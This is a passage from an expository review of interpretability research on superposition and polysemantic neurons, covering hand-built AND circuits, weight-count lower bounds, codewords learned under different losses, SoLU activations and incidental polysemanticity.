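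Collisions are the other source of failure. If three active features write the same sign onto one neuron, their sum is 3 and the staircase cuts it to 2. The proof keeps such collisions rare by assuming that k is below m^(1/3), or about 21 for 10,000 neurons.

A network can imitate a whole Boolean circuit by alternating the two kinds of layer. Suppose the circuit has depth L and n gates per layer, with at most k active at the input and in each later layer. Hänni and colleagues state that a network of depth 2L and width of order n^(2/3)k², up to logarithms, then gives the right answer on all but a negligible fraction of inputs. Shi and colleagues describe the argument for this result as a proof sketch with draft supporting material, so it is less secure than the single-layer results.

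Correction also depends on a clear gap between "present" and "absent". Features that a threshold can only just separate may not be usable. Hänni and colleagues give an example of two such features for which no MLP layer can compute a separable AND, because some inputs lie arbitrarily close to the threshold. All their results concern features that are either on or off, and they acknowledge that real networks may also use continuous or dense features. If real networks do compute with shared neurons, though, studying single neurons would be a poor way to understand them. They predict that a network relying heavily on superposition would have few features confined to one neuron or even a handful.

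### How many weights a chosen computation needs

The all-pairs layer computes every AND, and its readouts select the useful ones. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) uses a counting argument to prove a lower bound on the size of a network that computes only a chosen list of ANDs.

The ANDs of N fixed pairs of inputs can be arranged at a network's outputs in N! orders, each of which is a different function. If one architecture can compute all of these functions, it needs a different parameter setting for each, so most orders need at least log₂(N!) bits of parameters, which is of order N log N. For a million ANDs, this is about 18.5 million bits, or about 1.2 million weights of 16 bits each. A square weight matrix with that many weights has about 1,075 rows, so this bound allows more than 900 computed features per neuron.

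A network with a fixed number of square layers and a fixed number of bits per parameter needs at least order N log N parameters and √(N log N) neurons to compute N features. Equivalently, such a network of width m can compute at most order m²/log m features. Storing features takes far fewer neurons than computing them. If the number of active features is fixed, a width of order log N is enough to store N features.

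The argument assumes nothing about how the network computes, and it holds even if the network makes some mistakes. Adler and Shavit test the network on N inputs, each of which makes one of the ANDs true, and let it fail on any fixed fraction of them below one half. They consider only orders that differ from one another on more than twice that fraction of the tests. The network's answers are then still closer to the intended order than to any other in this set, as with a slightly garbled message in an error-correcting code. There are still enough such orders to give a bound that grows as N log N.

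Much of this bound comes from the order of the outputs. If only the set of ANDs matters, there are fewer functions to distinguish, and a network that makes no errors needs about N log₂(P/N) bits, where P is the number of possible input pairs. For a million ANDs chosen from the pairs among 10,000 inputs, that is about 5.6 million bits instead of 18.5 million.

Shi and colleagues explain that the lower bound and the result from Hänni and colleagues concern different tasks. Hänni and colleagues' layer seems to beat the bound because it computes about n²/2 ANDs with a width that grows only like √n. But the collection of all pairwise ANDs is a single fixed function, so no parameters are needed to specify which ANDs to compute. In the example with 1,000 inputs, the choice of ANDs is in the readers' 25 million weights, which aren't counted in the layer's width.

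### A codeword for each output

Adler and Shavit also built networks that come close to their lower bound. These compute any list of N ANDs with order √N · log N neurons, order N log² N parameters and a fixed number of layers. Both inputs and outputs are in superposition, and the answers are exact when at most two inputs are active. Thresholds remove all the noise, so any number of these networks can be chained without accumulating error.

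Adler and Shavit's main technique gives each AND, rather than each input, a random codeword, which is a set of neurons they call an output channel. Both inputs of an AND connect to every neuron in its channel, and a bias of −1 keeps those neurons at zero unless both inputs are active. Each neuron in the channel therefore computes the same AND, and the next layer averages over them to suppress interference from other channels that share some of the same neurons.

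The nine-neuron code from the previous section gives a small exact version with 24 inputs in twelve pairs. Each pair's AND uses one of the twelve lines as its codeword. Each input connects to the three neurons on its pair's line, and every neuron has a bias of −1. If both inputs of the pair on {1, 2, 3} are active, neurons 1, 2 and 3 each output 1, so their sum is 3. If one input from that pair and one from the pair on {1, 4, 7} are active, only neuron 1 receives two signals, so only neuron 1 fires and both lines' sums are 1. A threshold of 2.5 on each line's sum computes all twelve ANDs correctly when at most three inputs are active. With four active inputs it can fail, because one input from the pair on {1, 2, 3} and one from the pair on each of the three columns make neurons 1, 2 and 3 all fire although no AND is true.

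When an input takes part in many ANDs, it connects to the neurons of many codewords, and the output channels become crowded. Each codeword in the construction has about log N neurons. An input in N^(1/4) ANDs therefore connects to about N^(1/4) log N of the √N · log N neurons, and two such inputs share about log N neurons by chance, as many as a codeword has. For inputs in more ANDs than this, Adler and Shavit switch to one random code per input, as in the all-pairs layer. They use a third method for ANDs that combine an input in many ANDs with an input in few.

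Allowing up to k active inputs increases the number of neurons by a factor of order k · 2ᵏ · log n. For k = 8, k · 2ᵏ alone is 2,048.

### What a budget of nonzero weights rules out

Adler and Shavit interpret their lower bound as a limit on how far anyone can prune or distil a network without losing accuracy. Shi and colleagues caution that this holds only if the network's task and parameters fit the proof's assumptions. The bound applies to an architecture that must be able to compute any function in a large family, but any one function in it may need far fewer weights.

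With that caveat, the counting argument also applies to sparse networks, except that the positions of the nonzero weights carry information as well as their values. If one weight in a thousand is nonzero, each nonzero weight's position carries about 11 bits, on top of the 16 for its value. Computing a million ANDs in an arbitrary order then takes at least about 675,000 nonzero weights, so a network with a tenth as many can't do it, however many neurons it has.

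This limits how many features the network can compute but not how they are distributed over neurons. The nine-neuron network has 72 nonzero input weights and 36 reader weights, while twelve dedicated neurons would need 24 input weights and 12 reader weights. Sharing therefore saves a quarter of the neurons but triples the number of weights. As with the four-neuron code, a tight limit on weights favours dedicated neurons only if there are enough neurons to give each feature its own.

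### Similar codes in trained networks

None of these constructions shows that training would find such a code. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, looked for such codes in small trained networks. In the general scheme, which they call feature channel coding, the inputs to each computed feature connect to the same set of neurons, and every neuron in the set performs the computation.

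Adler and colleagues first trained a network with 16 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and one output to compute whether any of eight ANDs was true, with each input belonging to exactly one AND. The raw weights looked random, but among the neurons with positive output weights, the two inputs to each AND had nearly identical weights. Inputs 3 and 11, for example, both had positive weights on neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15. These neurons had clearly negative biases, as an AND requires. In networks trained on a plain OR of the inputs, the corresponding biases averaged close to zero.

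Neuron 4 responded to four of the eight ANDs. It reacted to inputs 3 and 4 together almost as it did to inputs 3 and 11, even though only 3 and 11 form an AND. The whole code still separates the two pairs, because 3 and 11 share six positive neurons and 3 and 4 share only two. Another neuron, with a negative output weight, helps cancel the false signal. The codes were so regular that Adler and colleagues could usually recover the entire formula without running the network, by matching each input to the one with the most similar weights, ignoring signs.

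This network was polysemantic but not in superposition, since it had sixteen neurons and only eight ANDs to compute. Adler and colleagues hypothesize, but haven't proved, that gradient descent found overlapping codes because there are many more of them than there are codes with one neuron per AND. If they are right, spare neurons alone won't make a network monosemantic, and some additional pressure, such as a penalty on connections, may be necessary.

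They then tried to push the networks into superposition, using ANDs of four inputs drawn from 32, and hidden layers of 16, 32 and 64 neurons. In each case, errors began when the number of ANDs reached about the number of neurons. They attribute this to a shortage of space in the weight matrix. With 32 neurons, about half have positive output weights, and about half of the input weights on those neurons are positive, giving about 256 positive weights. Each neuron in a codeword uses four of them, so there is room for about 64 codeword positions, or two for each of 32 ANDs. The trained networks reached almost exactly this number, and they became unreliable when the average fell below about two positions per AND.

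Adler and colleagues conclude that these networks didn't really achieve superposition, but the limit is not general. They report that networks trained on ANDs of two inputs could handle many more ANDs because the codewords could share more of their weights. A network trained on a different task does use such codes to compute twice as many functions as it has neurons. These tests also required less information than the hand-built networks provide, since the single output only had to show that some AND was true, not which one.

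Another of their experiments comes closer to reading out separate features. A network with 128 inputs and 128 hidden neurons learned to detect four consecutive ones anywhere in its input, where such a run can start in 125 places. The codes for these places were carried by 70 neurons with positive output weights, about 13 neurons per place. In 83% of test inputs, a simple decoder using only the neurons with positive output weights identified exactly which runs were present, although the network was never trained to report where they were. The layer had three more neurons than there were places, so this isn't superposition by the usual count, but most of the coding neurons were each used for several places.

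## A trained network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons

A layer with fewer neurons than functions has to share neurons between functions or leave some functions out, unlike the network that detected runs of ones. Experiments on one small network suggest that the outcome depends heavily on the error measure used in training.

Elhage and colleagues trained an early example of neuron sharing, a network whose 40 neurons approximated the absolute values of more than 40 inputs. They chose this function because a network can't compute it without using its ReLUs, whereas a model that only had to copy its inputs used positive biases to avoid the ReLUs' effect. Shi and colleagues describe one way the absolute-value network's neurons cooperate. When a neuron that serves one feature also excites the output of an unrelated feature, a second neuron pushes that output below zero, and a ReLU on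 the output clips it to zero. This turns harmful positive interference into harmless negative interference, but it depends on the output ReLU, which the network at the centre of the later dispute doesn't have.

### A low loss with two possible explanations

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons on 100 inputs as a test case for parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into components. Each input is active with probability 0.01. An active input has a value x between −1 and 1, and the network should output x + ReLU(x) for it. A fixed random matrix maps each input to a direction in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream. The neurons read from the stream and add their results to it, and the transpose of the same matrix reads out the 100 outputs. The stream already carries x, so the neurons seem to have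 only the 100 ReLUs left to compute.

Braun and colleagues compared the trained network with a naive one that uses one neuron for each of 50 functions and ignores the other 50. An ignored function has an average squared error of 1/6 when its input is active, so the average over all 100 functions is 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network had a lower error and treated all 100 inputs almost alike, but its outputs were too small. For an input of 1, it produced about 1.6 instead of 2.

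They interpreted this as a network that performs more computations than it has neurons. They called it "compressed computation" instead of computation in superposition because they suspected, but couldn't confirm, that the solution depended less on sparse inputs than superposition should.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the low loss to the residual connection. Random directions in a thousand dimensions overlap slightly, typically by about 0.03, even though there is room for 100 perpendicular ones. Each answer read from the stream therefore contains a little of every other active input, and the neurons must correct for this. Bhagat and colleagues collect the corrections in a "mixing matrix" M and show that the neurons' real target is ReLU(x) + Mx, where x is now the list of all inputs. A plain one-layer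 network trained on this target reproduced the original results.

The extra term can make the task easier, as a case with two inputs and one neuron shows. Suppose that one input is active at a time, with value 1 or −1. Without mixing, the neuron can either compute the ReLU of one input perfectly and ignore the other, or read both inputs and write half its activation to both outputs. Both options have an average squared error of 0.25. Now suppose the target also adds 0.2 of each input to the other's output. The target outputs for an input of 1 are then 1 and 0.2, and the shared neuron can write 0.6 to both. Its average error falls to 0.18, while that of the dedicated neuron rises to 0.28. The shared neuron does better because the two inputs now have more similar target outputs, even though its activation is still the same whichever input is active.

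A network with 100 inputs can learn to use combinations of them that M strengthens in this way. In the trained network, the directions that the neurons read from and wrote to lay mostly in the 50 dimensions where M has positive eigenvalues and so adds to the signal.

Bhagat and colleagues also changed M directly. When they set it to zero, the network no longer beat the naive loss on sparse inputs. When they made its entries larger, the loss fell until their typical size reached about 0.03, and then rose again. To test Braun and colleagues' idea that the residual connection might only help training, they took a network already trained with mixing and continued training it without mixing. The loss immediately returned to the naive level. They also built weights from a factorization of M alone, without training. These weights beat the naive loss too, but by less than the trained network did.

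Shi and colleagues point out that these are single runs without error bars, and Bhagat and colleagues haven't fully explained how the trained network works. But the failure without mixing isn't due to chance, because sharing neurons between functions doesn't reduce this network's squared error.

### Why the exponent of the loss matters

There are 100 inputs in which a single feature is active with value 1, and the network's outputs on them form the columns of a 100 × 100 table. Without mixing, the correct table is the identity matrix. The network's table has rank at most 50, because all outputs pass through 50 neurons and then a linear readout. By a standard theorem on low-rank approximation, any such table differs from the identity by a total squared error of at least 50. The naive network's error is exactly 50, because fifty entries are wrong by 1. A network that shares neurons between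 features can therefore at best match this error on these inputs. Sharing also causes errors when a positive and a negative input to the same neuron are active together, because they partly cancel.

A higher exponent breaks the tie. As the Welch bound says, 100 directions in 50 dimensions can't all overlap by less than 1/√99, or about 0.1. Suppose a network reaches this bound with equal overlaps, so that an active feature of value 1 produces s on its own output and leaks s/√99, in one direction or the other, onto each of the other 99. The errors are then:

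- **Squared error:** (1 − s)² + s², which is smallest at s = 0.5, where it equals 0.5. The naive network's average is also 0.5, since it misses half the features completely.
- **Fourth-power error:** (1 − s)⁴ + s⁴/99, which is smallest at s ≈ 0.82, where it is about 0.006. The naive network's average is still 0.5.

Raising an error of 0.1 to the fourth power gives 0.0001, so even 99 small leaks add very little to the loss, while a complete miss adds as much as before. In this idealized code, sharing gives a lower loss than dropping features when the exponent is above 2, and a higher loss when it is below 2.

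In *MSE loss does not generate superposition* (2026), Linda Linsefors and Phil worked out the same tie for very small cases. Their smallest case has three features, one active at a time, and two dimensions with a linear readout. The fourth-power column below shows the fourth-power loss for the same three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Average squared error | Average fourth-power error |
|---|---|---|
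| Drop one feature | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Give two features the same direction | 1/3 | 1/12 |
| Place three directions 120 degrees apart | 1/3 | 1/27 |

In small linear networks trained with squared error, the directions followed no clear pattern, and some were almost identical. With fourth-power error and one active feature, the directions spread out regularly.

Linsefors had come across the problem in another experiment, in which a network was trained to hold more small circuits than it had neurons. Adding noise to the inputs made the network put each circuit on far fewer neurons. Linsefors had expected it to settle on an intermediate number, because circuits on very few neurons are harder to tell apart, but it used almost as few as possible. If the loss is the same whether or not circuits share neurons, even a weak additional pressure can determine whether they do. A penalty on active neurons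 or on weights could be such a pressure, so a sparse network trained with squared error may lose its superposition more easily than one trained with another loss.

The tie also depends on the linear readout. The storage models of Elhage and colleagues learn superposition with squared error, but only with a ReLU on the output. Language models usually train with cross-entropy, which scores the probability the model gave to the correct next token. In Linsefors and Phil's experiments, cross-entropy produced superposition at least as clearly as fourth-power error did. Those networks had at most five features, but the result is a reason not to expect the same tie in language models.

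### Codewords learned under fourth-power error

A reader commenting on the forum version of *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* suggested using a task with more discrete answers, or a loss that penalizes outlying errors more. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tried the second idea in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. Heimersheim also co-authored the two earlier papers. They removed the residual connection and the random embedding, so 50 neurons without biases receive the 100 inputs directly and a linear readout produces the answers. Each input is active with probability 0.02, and the target is exactly ReLU(x), so there is no mixing term to exploit.

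With squared error, the network computed half the functions almost perfectly and ignored the rest, while with fourth-power error it computed all 100 about equally well. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measure this difference with the coefficient of variation of the error across features (the standard deviation divided by the mean), which equals 1 if half the features have no error and the other half have equal errors. It was 0.999 with squared error. With exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8 it was between 0.028 and 0.046, and it varied by at most 0.003 between runs from different random starting weights. The fourth power is therefore not special, as the idealized calculation also suggests.

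A network that always outputs 0 would also spread its errors evenly, so an even spread doesn't by itself prove that the trained network computes anything well. But the naive network's fourth-power loss was about 28 times the trained network's. The strongest alternative without superposition, which computes half the features and adds a constant to the outputs of the rest, still had 26 times the trained network's loss.

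The input weights fall into two separate groups, large positive values around 0.34 and small negative values around −0.02. An input's codeword is the set of neurons it connects to with large weights. Every codeword has 5 to 7 neurons, and every neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. When an input is positive, its small negative weights keep the neurons outside its codeword at zero.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this reading of the weights by swapping codewords. They took the activations that one feature produced on its own codeword and placed them on the neurons of a second feature's codeword. For every pair of codewords of equal length, the largest output was then the second feature's. If the readout distinguished features by activation strength, the first feature's output should still have been the largest. So the choice of neurons determines which feature has the largest output,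 as in the hand-built codes.

The readout is almost the pseudoinverse of the input weights, the matrix that comes closest to undoing them in the least-squares sense. The readout and the pseudoinverse have a cosine similarity of 0.996 when flattened into vectors. Because the codewords overlap little, the pseudoinverse is close to a rescaled transpose of the input weights, so the network reads each feature mainly from the neurons that encode it. Replacing the trained readout with a scaled pseudoinverse raised the loss by 15%. A network trained from the start with a pseudoinverse readout ended up only 5% worse, so most of that increase came from changing the readout after training.

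Given the list of codewords, three numbers describe the network fairly well: the weight for neurons in a codeword, the weight for neurons outside it, and the scale of the pseudoinverse. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim built networks from this description, including some with codewords that no network had learned.

| Network | Fourth-power loss, relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| Trained network | 1.00 |
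| Designed codewords of five neurons, overlaps reduced, three numbers | 1.12 |
| Learned codewords, three numbers | 1.13 |
| Random codewords of five neurons, three numbers | 1.90 |
| Half the features served, constant added for the rest | about 26 |
| Half the features served, the rest ignored | about 28 |
| Random network | about 56 |

The particular codewords that training found matter little, because designed ones with small overlaps do just as well. Even random codewords come much closer to the trained network's performance than any of the baselines. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim see something similar to random codewords in the pairwise-AND construction of Hänni and colleagues, though that construction handles on-or-off inputs and comes with guarantees, while this network approximates continuous functions.

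The approximation is not very accurate. For a single positive input, the output rises with a slope of about 0.81 instead of 1. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim explain this as a response to interference, because smaller outputs leak less onto the many inactive features. The idealized calculation gives nearly the same slope, 0.82, but it assumes that codewords overlap equally and that inputs occur one at a time. Neither is true of the real network, so the close match may be partly luck.

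Some of the remaining 13% is unexplained. The large weights are not all equal, and making them equal hurts performance. Neurons that belong to more codewords tend to have smaller weights, which accounts for about two thirds of the variation. But the weights vary almost as much when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fit them to a designed code in which every neuron belongs to the same number of codewords, so differences in that number can't fully explain the variation.

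They also restored the random embedding, still without the residual connection, and the network learned the same kind of solution. A network ten times larger, with 1,000 inputs, 500 neurons and an embedding in 500 dimensions, also spread its errors evenly, with a coefficient of variation of 0.06. When the original 100 inputs were embedded in 50 dimensions, the errors were less even, with a coefficient of 0.20. For these other sizes they checked only the spread of errors, not the codewords.

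### A network that learns a Bloom filter

Gibson (2026), in *Neural networks learn bloom filters*, found similar codewords in a network trained on a different task. The network receives a weighted sum of the vectors of a few tokens and has to assign equal probability to each of those tokens, whatever their weights, and zero probability to all other tokens. The vocabulary has many more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions.

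Here too, the input weights of the single ReLU layer fall into two groups, and the large ones give each token a codeword. Each token's output weights mark exactly the same neurons as its codeword. Gibson compares the result to a Bloom filter, a data structure that records a set by switching on several bits for each member. Checking whether an item is in the set works like the on-or-off reader from group testing, so it can give false positives but never false negatives.

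Contributions add up where codewords overlap, so some positions in the sum are much larger than others. The hidden layer brings them to nearly the same level. A ReLU with a residual connection can do this, since x − ReLU(x − t) equals t for every x above t. The output for a token then depends mainly on how many positions of its codeword are on.

The network's errors fit this account. Occasionally an absent token's codeword lies entirely inside the combined codewords of the tokens that are present, and the network then gives it about the same probability as those tokens. If one position of the codeword falls outside, the absent token gets a much lower probability. Overlap between the codewords of tokens present on the same input helps, because those tokens then switch on fewer positions in total, which leaves less room for false matches. Gibson's explanation is incomplete, however, because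 it doesn't explain why the correct tokens' probabilities are so nearly equal.

Computation in superposition had already arisen through training in the absolute-value network from 2022, although Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim write that no toy models showed this before Gibson's work. The newer experiments add a nearly complete account of the weights, which researchers can check by building equivalent networks by hand.

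### How sparse the learned code is

In the fourth-power network, a single positive input activates 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons. A TopK rule with K = 7 would keep them all, so the layer could look sparse even though it computes twice as many functions as it has neurons. This is direct evidence that a trained network can use few neurons per feature and still compute in superposition.

An input of −1 turns off the neurons in its own codeword, but the small negative weights now produce small positive signals, so most of the other neurons fire at about 0.02. TopK would remove most of these weak activations. They are only about a seventeenth as strong as those on a codeword, so the network might tolerate their loss, but Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did not impose TopK.

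The training didn't limit the number of weights either, and such a limit would disrupt the learned code more. The code uses about 550 large input weights, while 100 dedicated neurons would need only 100. It also has roughly 4,450 small negative weights, and a weight-sparse network would have to set nearly all of them to zero. With only 50 neurons, the network couldn't give each function its own, so it might shorten its codewords or drop features.

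Trained networks can also share neurons without using short codewords. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a network with a narrow hidden layer to compute the AND of every pair of its inputs, and the circuits it learned were dense. A limit on active neurons would interfere much more with dense circuits like these than with codewords of five neurons.

The shared neurons in the fourth-power network would also be easy to notice. Each one responds to 10 to 12 inputs with similar strength, so its strongest activations would come from several unrelated features. The network trained with squared error looks cleaner because each neuron is used for a single function, but it computes only half of what the task requires. Clean neurons in a sparse model could likewise mean that the model has dropped features. Comparing its performance with a dense model's is one way to check.

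All of these networks have a single hidden layer, and the features in their tasks are known and independent. In a language model, the features are unknown and often occur together, and later layers have to use the results. Testing whether a sparsity constraint removes shared codes under those conditions requires experiments on language models.

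## Early attempts to train superposition away

In 2022, Anthropic researchers changed the activation function of their language models so that features would line up with single neurons. They could then interpret a larger share of the neurons, but they also found signs that other features had only become harder to see.

### Neurons in competition

Many language models of the time used the GELU activation function, which multiplies each neuron's input by a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on that input. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, made the number depend on the other neurons too. If x is the list of inputs to a layer's neurons, their softmax linear unit (SoLU) computes

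SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x).

The softmax value of neuron i is e^(xᵢ) divided by the sum of these exponentials over all the neurons. The values add up to 1, and neurons with much larger inputs than the others get most of that total. Multiplying each input by its softmax value turns (4, 1, 4, 1) into roughly (2, 0, 2, 0).

SoLU also weakens any feature that is spread over several neurons. In a layer of eight neurons, a feature that gives one neuron an input of 4 and the others 0 produces an activation of about 3.5 in that neuron. A second feature gives four neurons an input of 2 each and the others 0. Its input vector has the same length, but each of the four activations is only 0.44. Training with SoLU therefore favors concentrating each feature on one neuron.

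To measure the effect, some of the researchers spent one or two minutes per neuron looking at text on which it fired strongly. They marked a neuron as interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. At each of five model sizes, they judged 60 neurons from a SoLU model and 60 from an ordinary model, without knowing which model a neuron came from. In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 35% of neurons were interpretable in the ordinary models and about 60% in the SoLU models. In the largest size, with 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters, the shares were 33% and 42%. That difference is only five neurons and could easily be due to chance. Elhage and colleagues didn't know why the benefit shrank. One of their guesses was that neurons in larger models represent more sophisticated concepts, which take longer than two minutes to recognize.

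### The normalization loophole

SoLU alone made models perform like ordinary ones that were 30–50% smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models. Elhage and colleagues fixed this by adding a layer normalization step directly after SoLU, which subtracts the layer's average activation from each neuron and divides by the standard deviation. With this step, every SoLU model performed like an ordinary model within about 5% of its size. The interpretability results above come from these normalized models, but the evaluators looked at the activations before normalization.

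Normalization undoes much of the suppression. Multiplying all the activations in a layer by the same number doesn't change the normalized result, so the denominator of the softmax cancels out. The rest of the network receives the same input as if the layer had computed x · eˣ and then normalized.

In the eight-neuron example, the spread-out feature's activations before normalization are 0.44, an eighth of the concentrated feature's 3.5. After normalization, the spread-out feature's four neurons are at 1 and the silent ones at −1, so the next layer can read the feature easily. The concentrated feature's neuron is at about 2.6. But if the concentrated feature is present at the same time, on a fifth neuron, the gap between the four neurons and the silent ones falls from 2 to about 0.2. Elhage and colleagues proposed that SoLU models therefore contain two tiers of features. Features with their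 own neurons dominate whenever they are present, and spread-out features have a large effect only when no feature from the first tier is present.

To look for this second tier, Elhage and colleagues compared inputs that activated a neuron weakly with inputs that activated it strongly, before and after normalization. One author sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". After normalization, weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to either word. The test was informal, and the author knew which examples were which, but the team thought the effect was too striking to dismiss.

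They also saw the recovered performance as circumstantial evidence for superposition, since it came after the models could use superposition again. However, they had originally added the normalization to fix the scale of the activations and make training easier, which could explain part of the recovery. A 16-layer model with the extra normalization but without SoLU was also about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU models in interpretability, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate.

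Later work has been less favourable to SoLU. In a note added after publication, Elhage and colleagues wrote that they had become more pessimistic about their measure, because a neuron's strongest activations become a poor guide to its weaker ones when a network is designed to make the strongest ones easy to interpret. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* points out that researchers use several criteria for monosemantic units, including firing on a coherent set of inputs and playing a single causal role, and that a unit can meet one and fail another. A SoLU neuron could fire strongly on a coherent set of inputs and still not play a single causal role, because later layers also receive its amplified weak activations.

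The clean neurons probably did reflect real features, though. When Bricken and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to a one-layer ReLU transformer, they found features for base64 text, hexadecimal numbers and capital letters that resembled neurons in the one-layer SoLU model. They concluded that SoLU may make some neurons more interpretable while making others even less so. *Understanding AI from the Inside* argues more generally that constraining one part of a network may leave the incentive for superposition intact, and gives this as a reason to constrain the whole network, for example through its weights.

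### Why a single active neuron can still be polysemantic

Bricken and colleagues also tried a much stricter constraint, training models for sparse activations up to the limit of one active neuron in the layer at a time. This eliminated superposition, but individual neurons still responded to several unrelated features.

Their explanation depends on cross-entropy loss, which for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The loss is 0 when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. A prediction that spreads probability over many tokens, including the correct one, therefore has a far lower loss than one that gives the correct token almost no probability.

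Suppose that a neuron either fires or stays silent. It is silent in so many contexts that the model's best prediction is then to give 1,000 tokens equal probability. Two other contexts, A and B, are equally common and have different next tokens. The neuron can serve one of them or both:

| | Loss in A | Loss in B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The neuron fires only in A | 0 | ln 1000 ≈ 6.9 | 3.5 |
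| The neuron fires in both | ln 2 ≈ 0.7 | ln 2 ≈ 0.7 | 0.7 |

When the neuron serves both contexts, the model gives each token a probability of one half. This neuron is polysemantic, but it has merged A and B instead of storing them in superposition. Sharing the neuron is still better when A is much more common than B, because the model can then give A's token most of the probability. Using the neuron for A alone becomes better only when B is about 370 times rarer than A.

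The example in Bricken and colleagues has no such background of other contexts. Four equally common features each predict a different token, and the model has only one neuron. If the neuron fires for one feature, the model predicts that feature's token perfectly and assigns equal probability to the other three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two features, the model always assigns equal probability to two tokens, for a lower loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Dedicating the neuron to one feature is worse because a neuron that fires a quarter of the time conveys only 0.81 bits about the next token, while one that fires half the time conveys one bit.

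Squared error doesn't create the same incentive. If the target is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others, the total error over A and B is about 1 whether the neuron serves both contexts or only A, the same tie as in the previous section. If errors in A count double, serving only A is better, with a total error of 1 compared with at least 4/3 for sharing. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge this exception, but language models don't train on squared error, and the researchers concluded that changes to the architecture could not make a language model fully monosemantic.

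The argument assumes the layer has too few neurons to represent every feature without sharing. With three neurons, each of the first three features could have its own neuron and the fourth could be indicated by all three being inactive, so the loss would be zero without any sharing. A wide enough layer would therefore remove the incentive for superposition, but it might have to be extremely wide. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons, and they kept finding new and rarer features as the dictionaries grew.

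They did use squared error to train the sparse autoencoders, partly because it avoids this problem. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) shows that this protection is limited. In its theoretical model, an autoencoder that has to reconstruct activations accurately under a limit on its code can still end up with polysemantic units when features often occur together. This can happen even with two independent features, since if each is present on 80% of inputs, they occur together on 64%, which is often enough.

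### Features that merge by accident

Even when a network has enough neurons, its random initial weights can cause two features to share a neuron. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues present this as a second cause of polysemantic neurons, besides a shortage of neurons. A preliminary version, *Incidental polysemanticity*, demonstrates the effect in a small network.

The network has n features and at least as many neurons. Feature i has a vector Wᵢ with one weight per neuron, and the network uses the same weights to write the feature into the neurons and to read it back. Only the output has a ReLU, so the neurons can take negative values. Each training input has exactly one feature present, with value 1. The training loss is the squared error plus an L1 penalty, which is a constant λ times the sum of the absolute activations.

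The penalty pushes every nonzero weight towards zero with the same strength, λ. The squared error pushes the weights in Wᵢ away from zero, with a strength proportional to each weight's own size, until the squared length of Wᵢ reaches 1. Ignoring interference from other features, a weight grows only if its absolute value is above

λ / (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²),

where ‖Wᵢ‖² is the squared length. With λ = 0.01 and a squared length of 0.9, for example, the threshold is 0.1, so a weight of 0.15 grows while a weight of 0.05 shrinks. As the surviving weights grow, the squared length gets closer to 1 and the threshold rises, which eliminates more weights. In the end only one neuron represents the feature, usually the one that had the largest weight at the start. This takes an amount of training proportional to 1/λ.

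Nothing in this process prevents two features from settling on the same neuron. With m neurons, two features have their largest initial weights on the same one with probability 1/m. What happens next depends on the signs of those weights:

- **Same sign:** each feature produces a false signal for the other. Training shrinks both weights, and at least one of the features usually loses that neuron.
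- **Opposite signs:** each feature pushes the other's output below zero, where the output ReLU removes it. The overlap costs nothing, so training leaves both features on the neuron.

A layer with n features and m neurons has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, and about half of the collisions have opposite signs, so the expected number of shared neurons is about n²/(4m). For 256 features, this predicts 64 shared neurons in a layer of 256 and four in a layer of 4,096. The authors trained networks across this range, and the number of polysemantic neurons followed the formula fairly closely. Adding neurons is an inefficient way to remove this sharing, since reducing the expected number to one would take 16,384 neurons, or 64 for every feature. The authors suggest splitting a shared neuron into two slightly different copies and continuing to train, in the hope that each copy will keep one feature.

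The L1 penalty causes features to line up with neurons. Without it, nothing would favor this alignment, because rotating the hidden layer wouldn't change the loss. But the penalty also makes some accidental overlaps permanent.

The collision in this network couldn't occur in an ordinary MLP layer with ReLU neurons, because those neurons can't output a negative value to indicate a second feature. The authors note that overlaps can also be harmless for other reasons, such as when two features never occur in the same context and the context shows which one is meant. A commenter on the forum version objected that the result probably depends on features never being present together, and predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply if they sometimes were. Two features with opposite signs on one neuron cancel when both are present, so training would then favor separating them. The authors replied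 that most unrelated features rarely occur together in practice, but agreed that someone should test how much this matters. Shi and colleagues conclude that the work establishes the mechanism in simplified settings.

### Toy networks with a neuron for every feature

Well-chosen random starting weights can also favour neurons that each represent one feature. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) trained networks with squared error to recover 512 features from a random projection into 64 dimensions. Each feature was present with probability 1/64, so an input had eight active features on average. The networks had 1,024 ReLU neurons, twice the number of features. This setup resembles an MLP layer reading from a residual stream that holds more features than it has dimensions.

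Networks trained with different learning rates reached the same loss in very different ways. At low rates, many neurons responded to most of the features. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each, five had two, and the other four had neurons that were nearly monosemantic. (A neuron counted as monosemantic if one feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its total response when the features were tested one at a time.)

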